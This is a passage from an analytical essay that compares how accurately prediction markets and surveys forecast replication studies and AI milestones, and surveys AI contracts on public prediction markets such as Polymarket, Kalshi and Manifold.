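Of the 41 replications completed by the time of publication, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets predicted 29 of the 41 results correctly, or 71%. The average survey answer predicted 23 of 40 correctly, or 58%, since one study had no survey data. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who said they knew the topic well, the survey predicted only 20 of 40 correctly, no better than chance. The drop is only three findings, but it's a bad sign for a stake-weighted survey, which also relies on people knowing which topics they understand well. Stakes might still work better than self-ratings, because people can call themselves experts without risking anything.

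### Four projects and 103 findings

In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) combined these results with those of three later projects that used nearly the same procedure. They included survey answers only from people who also traded, so both methods drew on the same forecasters. The table shows how many findings each method predicted correctly and its average absolute error, which is the average gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0).

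| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Market error | Survey error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 | 0.431 | 0.485 |
| Economics | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0.414 | 0.409 |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 | 0.354 | 0.394 |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 0.303 | 0.348 |
| All | 103 | 50 | 75 | 68 | 0.384 | 0.423 |

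The markets predicted 73% of the findings correctly, and the surveys predicted 66% correctly. Both the preprint and the published version report these percentages. Each also has a table listing a total of 76 correct market forecasts, but the figures for the four projects add up to 75.

Gordon and colleagues found no significant difference between the markets' 75 correct forecasts and the surveys' 68 (p = 0.29). Their test treats the two sets of forecasts as independent, although both cover the same findings. The published counts imply that the market and survey forecasts differed on only 11 findings, and that the markets were right about nine of them. A test on those 11 findings suits the data better and gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is moderately good evidence that the markets classified findings more accurately, but it rests on very few cases.

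The difference in absolute error was significant (p < .001), and the survey did slightly better only in the economics project. But absolute error is a poor way to compare the two methods because, like a payment proportional to the stated probability, it rewards exaggeration. Market prices were more extreme than the survey averages in all four projects, so this measure favours them even if prices that extreme weren't justified.

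Other ways of combining the survey answers remove much of the gap. Taking the median answer instead of the mean cuts the survey's absolute error from 0.422 to 0.412. Using the share of respondents who thought a finding would probably replicate cuts it to 0.39, about four-fifths of the way to the market's 0.384. These shares and the market prices both had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 14 for the mean survey answer. Most of the market's lead in absolute error therefore seems to come from more extreme forecasts.

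The gap between markets and surveys is small on the Brier score, which penalises overconfidence. *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys* (Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer, 2019), an earlier poster on the same 103 findings, gives 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys. Forecasting 50% for every finding would have scored 0.25.

The poster also reports that the market was beaten by a survey average using only the quarter of respondents whose answers varied most from one finding to another. This average was right 76% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.181. The idea is that people who give every study about a 60% chance probably can't tell strong studies from weak ones. The method would be useful in a survey of AI researchers because the organisers could select respondents before any question had resolved. But the team noticed the pattern in the same data they used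 to test it. The published paper instead reports an average that weights all respondents by how much their answers varied, and its error (0.407) was larger than the market's.

### A simple rule and a shared bias

A simple rule based on p-values predicted replication as accurately as the markets. Of the 103 findings, 34 of the 46 with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated, compared with 16 of the other 57. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right 75 times, as often as the markets were. Prices did contain extra information, since they correlated more closely with the outcomes than the rule's predictions did (0.58 against 0.46). Yet combining prices with p-values gave better predictions than prices alone, according to the poster, so the traders had not made full use of the p-values in the original papers.

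Trading also did not correct the researchers' optimism. The average survey answer was 61% and the average final price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the 72 with higher prices replicated. Part of the gap may be because the two earliest projects used samples that could have missed some real effects. But when nearly everyone shares a bias, traders have hardly anyone to bet against, and few people took part often enough to learn from their losses. If AI researchers as a group are too optimistic or pessimistic about timelines, a single round of trading would probably not correct the bias.

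### What the traders had that the respondents lacked

Because the survey always came first, the comparison can't show that money improved the forecasts. Before the markets closed, the same people had up to two more weeks to read the original papers, talk to colleagues and see from the prices what others thought. Any of these might have improved a second survey just as much.

Gordon and colleagues estimate that 65% of the fall in the markets' error came in the first hour and 90% within a week. If all the markets opened at 50%, an error of 0.5, the error fell to about 0.42 in the first hour, which matched the survey's error. Traders may have started by entering the opinions they had just given in the survey. The rest of the improvement came later, when they could see and respond to one another's trades.

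Surveying people before they traded could also have made the surveys look more accurate than they would be without a market. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that the prospect of trading may improve the survey answers. People who are about to bet on 20 studies have a reason to read about them first, and ESPAI's respondents have no such reason. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the survey and the market. A third group that answered the survey twice, two weeks apart and without trading, would help to separate the effect of time from the effect of trading.

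### Newer and larger trials

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran markets on 28 replications by a team at the University of Hong Kong, with $50 for each trader. The market and the survey were each right about 18 findings. Someone who predicted that every study would replicate would have been right about 16. The market again had a lower absolute error than the survey (0.40 against 0.46, p = .011), but the difference in Brier scores (0.22 against 0.24) was not significant. Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that such a small gain justifies the extra cost of a market.

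DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for a far larger effort. A team called Replication Markets collected forecasts on about 3,000 claims from social science papers, in monthly rounds of about 300. The team used both prediction markets and surveys that rewarded accuracy, according to the abstract of *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. A rival team, repliCATS, had small groups estimate each claim's chances, discuss it and then revise their estimates. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) gives success rates of 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS. Each figure comes from the team's best-performing measure, so both may be slightly too high. The figures also compare trading with group discussion, so they don't show whether market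 prices were more accurate than survey answers.

Such a comparison exists for the part of the programme that covered early research on the COVID-19 pandemic. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports how Replication Markets did on 29 claims, of which 19 replicated. The opening prices, which the organisers set using the original p-values, were right 76% of the time. The final prices were right 69% of the time, and the average survey answer 72%. With 29 claims, these percentages differ by only one or two findings. This trial is especially relevant because survey respondents were also paid for accuracy, and the market showed no advantage over the survey.

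Adding the Hong Kong and COVID-19 replications to the earlier 103 gives 160 findings. The markets predicted 113 of them correctly and the surveys 107, which reduces the markets' lead from seven percentage points to four.

Surveys and markets both did poorly when researchers had to forecast new results. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a project in which 39 participants forecast tests of 22 hypotheses, most of which were not replications of earlier results. Marcoci and colleagues report that the survey and the market were each right only half the time. The sample is small, but the forecasters probably did poorly partly because they had no original p-value to go on.

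### From replications to AI milestones

The procedure would be fairly easy to transfer in practice. Researchers can trade on more than 20 questions at once, and a market maker keeps prices moving with fewer than 30 traders per question. Funding a $100 account for every active trader in Dreber and colleagues' two rounds would cost about $9,200, a small part of what ESPAI spends on fees. But some people who were willing to answer the survey would not go on to trade. In the two Hong Kong rounds, 148 people finished the survey and only 114 of them traded. Losing the others hardly affected the accuracy of the survey average, but such losses would matter more for measuring what a whole profession thinks.

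Payment is harder to transfer to forecasts of AI milestones. Dreber and colleagues could promise to settle bets within months, by a rule that left little room for argument. Even for replication studies, organisers had to choose among rules. Many Labs 2 required a p-value below 0.0001 because its samples were so large, and eight of the Hong Kong questions combined several tests. A milestone such as wiring a new house leaves much more to dispute, including how much help the robot may have and how often it must succeed.

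Replication outcomes are also fairly independent, since one psychology study's failure to replicate is only weak evidence about whether the next will. AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together because many depend on the same advances in models and computing power, so a method that did well on ESPAI's 39 tasks might just have been lucky about the overall pace of progress. The 160 replications are therefore stronger evidence about the two methods than 160 AI milestones would be, though they still leave the size of the market's advantage unclear.

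Traders in replication markets had almost no power over the results, and Dreber and colleagues excluded the few who had some. But staff at AI companies may know that an unreleased model has already reached a milestone, and some can influence when the company announces it. Letting them trade would probably make prices more accurate, because they include many of the best-informed forecasters, but it would discourage outsiders, who could expect to lose to them. Manipulation is a more serious worry in markets with larger sums, since nobody is likely to delay a model to win a bet with $50 or $100 at stake.

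Expertise in AI may also help less than people assume. In the COVID-19 project, repliCATS found no significant difference in accuracy between undergraduates and more experienced researchers, who had taken more statistics courses and published more papers. Marcoci and colleagues also cite a survey about five cancer studies in mice, none of which replicated. The respondents had published an average of about 90 papers, and they correctly predicted whether the replication would find a significant effect in only 30% of cases.

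The procedure would fit AI research best where the question resembles a replication, such as whether a reported training method will work when another laboratory tries it. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* recommends contracts on the outcome of a specified experiment, because a single event rarely settles a scientific hypothesis. Where tests are expensive, Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many claims and then testing a random few. Traders wouldn't know which claims the organisers would test, so they would have a reason to forecast all of them carefully. The organisers could, for example, open markets on 50 reported AI results, rerun five of them, and refund the bets on the other 45.

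## How surveys, panels and markets have done on AI milestones

Forecasts of AI progress are harder to compare than forecasts of replication, because the groups of forecasters answered different questions at different times. Since 2022, most groups have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and tasks, and rewards for accuracy did not prevent this.

### ESPAI's milestones after ten years

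ESPAI has the longest record. In 2016, its 352 respondents estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 a mostly new group answered the same questions. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded both sets of answers, using the median year in which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance.

Alexander judged the 2016 group "just right", with six milestones arriving earlier than expected and six later. The dates in the accompanying table instead show six early, two on time and eight late. On either count, the group's forecasts were not strongly biased toward early or late dates. The only milestone outside its 90% range was the video game *Angry Birds*, which AI had not mastered by the end of that range.

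The 2022 group's forecasts looked much worse. By the time Alexander graded them, AI had reached nine of the milestones, each before its median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Three had happened before the survey. The poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median respondent didn't expect a machine good enough to win the tournament until 2027. In 2021, AI had learned to write simple sorting programs in Python and to group unfamiliar objects into classes, but respondents expected both in 2025.

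Grace had kept these milestones, which AI had already met, so that the two surveys would match. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask them about something AI could already do. But their forecasts were just as far off for five milestones that AI had not yet met. They expected these to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT met them when it came out three months after the survey closed.

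Stakes would probably have helped with the poker question, since anyone with money on it could have found the answer in a few minutes. They would have helped less with the milestones that ChatGPT met. Respondents could have studied the published models more carefully, but they could not have looked up ChatGPT, which did not exist yet in the summer of 2022.

Alexander's comparison also came too early to be fair to the 2022 group. The earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could have arrived before its median date but none could have missed it. The hardest milestones had also not been reached, and progress in mathematics has since changed the comparison. For proving theorems worthy of a top journal, the median date was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. In September 2026, Terence Tao and other Fields medalists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment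 of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems. The 2016 median was therefore about 40 years too late, and the 2022 median about 11 years too late.

The earlier group's median date for AI matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051, and the later group's was 2027. AI now solves research problems much harder than the contest's, so the later group seems to have been much closer here too. Its forecasts were better than the earlier group's on the hardest mathematics but bad on the language tasks that ChatGPT was about to master.

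Neither group was good at predicting which tasks AI would master first. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method. In 2022, the milestone with the earliest median date was *Angry Birds*, which AI had still not reached when Alexander wrote.

Many of the answers also look like round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians fell exactly ten years ahead, in 2026, and in 2022, 16 fell exactly five years ahead, in 2027. Alexander suggests that people pick a distance that sounds reasonable for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the current year is. The median date moved three years later between the two surveys, compared with six years if everyone had done this and none if everyone had kept to the same calendar year.

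Some of the grading is debatable. Alexander counted the Atari milestone as not yet achieved, although DeepMind's system of March 2020 had arguably met it. Two other milestones, on transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, are listed as achieved in one of Alexander's tables and as not yet achieved in another. Regrading them would change the tallies somewhat, but the forecast of 2066 for publishable theorems would still be wrong.

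### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, allows a more direct comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. It produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction from AI mentioned earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded the 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The tournament was therefore closer to a prediction poll than to an opinion survey like ESPAI.

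By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about how well AI would do on tests. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
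| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures for the first three tests are presumably the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as AI achieved. A well-calibrated group would average about 50% on many such questions, because results would fall above and below its median forecast equally often. Both groups were well below that. The superforecasters clearly expected too little progress, but four questions are too few to measure the bias precisely, particularly since the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

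Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts were more optimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Different specialists answered the climate and AI questions, so this doesn't prove that the AI experts were right because of optimism rather than knowledge of AI, but general optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern.

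In the tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and this combined forecast probably beat the no-change formula but did not beat the trend formula. The formulas benefited from the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or figures that change slowly. Even so, a test of whether a market improves AI forecasts should compare it with a trend line as well as a survey.

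Weighting people by their past accuracy worked well in the Good Judgment Project, but it would have made little difference to the tournament's long-term forecasts. Participants who did well on the resolved questions held much the same views about existential risk as those who did badly, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. If a stake-weighted survey carried winnings over from questions about 2025 to questions about 2100, the more accurate participants would gain weight, but the average forecast might hardly change.

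### One gold medal at different dates

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In 2022, experts had put the probability of this at 8.6% and superforecasters had put it at 2.3%. Their Brier scores are 0.84 and 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

The experts had given the event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, although the two scores look similar. If the two groups had bet equal budgets in the pool of logarithmic bettors described earlier, the price would have been about 5.5%, almost as wrong as the surveys. But the experts would have left with 79% of the money, which would have given them much more influence over the price on the next question.

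Comparing these scores with the odds on a forecasting site or a market in 2025 would be unfair. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved Olympiad problems at a silver-medal standard, which gave later forecasters a large advantage over the people who answered in 2022. Suppose one well-informed person put the chance of gold by 2025 at 5% in August 2022, 30% in August 2024 and 60% in June 2025. That person's Brier scores would be 0.90, 0.49 and 0.16. A market that opened in the spring of 2025 could therefore have beaten the tournament's experts even if most of its traders were mediocre forecasters.

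For a fair comparison, the organisers would have to take the market price on the day people answered the survey. They could also let respondents update their answers and then average both methods' scores over the same days, as Crane and Strumpf did with election models and markets. The survey and the market would also have to use the same rules for what counts as a yes. Some versions of the question might accept a company's announcement, while others might require the Olympiad's own judges to mark the answers or the system to read the problems in ordinary language. Each added condition makes a yes less likely, so a lower price could reflect stricter rules rather than greater doubt about AI.

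None of the reviews of ESPAI, the persuasion tournament and the later surveys of AI progress scores a market on the same questions and dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The separate records can still show a consistent bias, such as the superforecasters' pessimism about how AI would do on tests, and they allow comparisons between groups that answered the same questions at the same time. They don't show whether a market would have beaten any of these groups.

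### A one-year survey of people who expected fast progress

Forecasters did better in the 2025 AI survey, which asked where AI would stand at the end of that year. The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. About three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's respondents did.

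The table gives the median forecasts. The starting values for the machine-learning, software and mathematics tests include results from OpenAI's o3 model that came out while the survey was being prepared or shortly afterwards.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
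| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark forecasts were mostly right, and remarkably good on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. That is a little generous for OSWorld, where the review called the forecast fairly close when the outcome stood at 66.3%. A later correction raised the outcome to 72.6%, nearly 13 points above the median forecast. The misses also look larger relative to the changes people were trying to predict. SWE-bench rose by about 9 points instead of the expected 16, and Cybench by 47 instead of 27.

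Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high ones, since a model that excels at hacking contests might attract unwelcome attention from regulators. On SWE-bench, respondents expected companies to train hard for a famous test, and they overestimated the score. Respondents were therefore forecasting the companies' choices as well as the technology, and traders in a market on these tests would have to do the same.

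Epoch AI was most struck by how far respondents underestimated revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date, since revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents used growth rates that at most tripled revenue, which would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting about three times as much as pollsters found.

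Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers of its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. Survey organisers can drop such a question, but a market's operators would have to return traders' money or find another rule for settling it.

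The survey's good benchmark results should not be credited to its design. Its respondents forecast one year ahead, compared with three years for the persuasion tournament's participants, and answered after ChatGPT had shown how fast AI could advance. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not significant.

### Forecasting METR's time horizon

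More recent forecasts concern the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR gives the model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is much shorter.

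In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

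The experts' and superforecasters' medians almost exactly match a long-run trend line. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If the 80% horizon started at 1.5 hours in April and doubled every seven months, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. The panellists' combined judgement added little to this calculation, though they may not have done it themselves.

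The trend has since become steeper. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. They found that, on a new set of harder tasks, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. This is a 50% horizon, so it can't be used to score LEAP's forecasts directly. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from its level in early May, it would have reached about 12 hours by early December, or about six hours at half that speed. These extrapolations suggest that the median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours were much too low.

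LEAP's experts also gave a 50% chance that some model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028. On the faster of the two extrapolations, models reached that horizon in autumn 2026.

Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI survey, forecast on January 14, 2026 that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The best measured figure at the time was about five hours. By early March, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours was close to the forecast, so Cotra may have given up on it too soon, although the match may be partly luck because the new tasks are harder than the old ones.

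METR's measure would be awkward for a market because it is unreliable at high values. METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A month later, METR (2026) tested the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. A market could settle on METR's published number, but traders would then be betting partly on when METR writes harder tasks.

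Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the Mythos preview, that would mean a horizon anywhere from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours, a much wider range than the six-minute difference between LEAP's experts and superforecasters.

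A larger dispute is over how well the horizon reflects performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. By Naam's ratios, models had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark figure used for comparison, 26.7 hours for September, is Naam's own reconstruction from a separate index of AI abilities. It is close to METR's 27 hours only by coincidence, since METR's figure is for 50% success.

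Part of the gap may come from the internal tasks. If employees sometimes ask for things that no model or person could do, even a very good model can't reach 80% on them. Naam answers objections of this kind. Even so, the gap is large enough that forecasters could be too pessimistic about the benchmark and too optimistic about office work at the same time. LEAP asked about the benchmark, so its forecasts should be scored on it, but a good or bad score may not be a reliable guide to automation.

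### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast thousands of events and earn points for accuracy. Its users don't trade contracts, so it is a large prediction poll rather than a market. The main forecast for each question gives more weight to users who have been right before, much as the Good Judgment Project's formula did.

Vasco Grilo, a forecaster whose analysis Alexander cites, scored Metaculus on 1,373 yes/no questions, 56 of which were about AI. Grilo compared its forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the AI ones. The gain on AI questions was about 70% of the overall gain, though Alexander describes it as about half. Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about AI, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that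 AI is harder to forecast.

These questions are mostly about the next few months or years. The site's long-range forecasts of general AI have been much less steady. One popular question is when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes a video game and the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years and fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published results from its PaLM language model. It changed little after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

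Some users said that PaLM had confirmed that larger models would keep improving. Others thought that the earlier forecast had been absurd and that the news only prompted people to revisit it. The second explanation suggests that awarding points for accuracy may not keep a forecast up to date. A user gains little by correcting a date in the 2050s, since nobody will score it for decades, and several knowledgeable people seem to have left the forecast alone until the news reminded them of it.

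### Current dates for general AI

The forecasts of when AI will match people across most kinds of work now differ by about twenty years, or by almost ninety if ESPAI's question on full automation is included. The table gives each group's middle estimate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system with roughly human ability across a wide range of work, though each group defines it differently.

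| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI respondents | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| 2025 AI survey respondents | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | AGI, judged by sets of tests | About 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
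| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

The Metaculus date comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which found that the site's estimates had shrunk from 50 years to five. It also places the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models that extrapolate from computing power, in the 2030s. Cotra's well-known 2020 model of this kind compared the computing power needed to train an AI with that of the human brain. It gave a median of 2052, which Cotra moved to 2040 two years later.

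The median expert in LEAP gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel, and 2050 as the median date if it does. Half of 80% gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, so the overall chance would reach 50% later, somewhere in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different answers.

LEAP's date is probably so late mainly because of who answered. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI trends expect faster progress than economists and policy researchers do. A harder target can't explain the late date, because LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, whereas HLMI also includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. LEAP does require the AI to cost no more than five times as much as a human worker, and the panel has to agree that such an AI exists, but neither condition seems likely to add twenty years.

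Track records don't help much in choosing between 2030 and 2050 as the date for AGI. In the 2025 survey, people with short and long timelines were about equally accurate. ESPAI's respondents, the tournament's superforecasters and probably LEAP's panellists all underestimated progress on specific tests, which is some reason to favour the earlier dates. But the 2025 survey also showed that forecasts of benchmark scores and forecasts of real-world effects can err in opposite directions, and LEAP's definition of AGI depends on what a commercial product can do in nearly every office job.

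*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the general move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because several independent methods share it. The methods are less independent than that suggests, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers see the same new systems and read one another's forecasts. Cotra, for example, revised her forecast in 2022 partly because GPT models had impressed her, as they had many Metaculus users.

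The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

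## AI contracts on public prediction markets

Traders on public prediction markets trade millions of dollars of AI contracts in a typical month, but most of that money is bet on which company is currently ahead. In the largest series, on Polymarket, they bet on which company will have the "best" AI model at the end of the month. The winner is the company at the top of the text leaderboard on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' comparisons of their answers. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the monthly results. Google won in October 2026, after eight consecutive wins by Anthropic, and on November 24 the market price implied a 97% chance that Google would win again.

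### What people can bet on

Kalshi runs a similar market, but each of its contracts names a single model. Under the contract terms (*TOPMODEL*), the winner is the model ranked first at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. If two models tie, the higher score wins, then the larger number of votes, then the earlier release. Polymarket checks the same leaderboard at noon and breaks any remaining tie by the alphabetical order of the companies. A new leader that appeared at 11 a.m. could therefore win on Polymarket and lose on Kalshi. In July, September and October 2026, every model listed on Kalshi lost because the top model was not listed there.

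Some contracts are even shorter. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* offered a contract on the top model on July 6, 2026, with Claude at 98 cents, ChatGPT at 2, and Gemini and two others at 1 cent each. The prices add up to 103 cents, so they can't all be probabilities. The total may exceed 100 partly because a price can't go below one cent, however unlikely the outcome.

Traders can also bet on product launches and people. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* mentions contracts on whether Sam Altman will leave OpenAI. The Information reports that Polymarket offers bets on the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only to customers outside the United States. Company and financial markets together make up about 1% of Kalshi's trading, or $800 million.

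Contracts on what AI will be able to do attract far less money. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists five contracts with $95,000 in total trading, including $38 in the latest 24 hours. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* shows $78,000 in trading on a Polymarket contract that stood at 12% in early June 2026.

| Contract | Exchange | Total volume |
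|---|---|---|
| Company with the top model, December 2025 | Polymarket | $36.3 million |
| Company with the top model, October 2026 | Polymarket | $4.2 million |
| Named model on top, October 2026 | Kalshi | $97,000 |
| Any model reaching a given Arena score by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | $95,000 |
| OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | $78,000 |

Contracts on AGI measure something different from ESPAI's question on HLMI, although they sound the closest to it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists prices of 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. The contract pays if OpenAI itself announces that it has attained AGI. The answer would be no if a rival got there first, or if OpenAI built such a system but avoided the term. An exaggerated press release could make the answer yes. These prices therefore can't be compared with LEAP's median of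 2050, which depends on the judgement of a panel.

Manifold is closer to a researcher survey because its users write and resolve their own questions. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) counted well over 2,000 markets there in August 2024, compared with 504 on Polymarket and 312 on Kalshi, and many of those they studied concerned AI and how fast it will develop. Manifold's currency, Mana, has little cash value. During their study, 100 Mana bought a $1 donation to charity, and users also competed for places on a leaderboard. Even these small stakes mattered to users. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation value of Mana by 90%, the number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold in a week.

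Manifold's prices have been well calibrated overall, and its Brier scores are slightly worse than Metaculus's. But its markets are typically small, with an average of 27 traders in one study. According to an informal survey, most users were interested in or aligned with the rationalist movement, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. A Manifold price on AI is therefore a poor measure of what AI researchers as a profession believe.

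### Money locked up for years

Most of ESPAI's questions concern events that are years or decades away, and contracts on such events can stay mispriced because they tie up a trader's money for much longer than monthly contracts do. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a milestone is reached sells for 50 cents, and a trader thinks the milestone is 60% likely. The expected gain from buying it is 10 cents, which is an excellent return if the contract settles tomorrow. If it settles in five years, the trader could instead put the 50 cents into a bond paying 4% a year and have 60.8 cents at the end, a gain of 10.8 cents without risk. The trader therefore buys the bond, and the contract's price stays at 50 cents even though the trader thinks it is too low.

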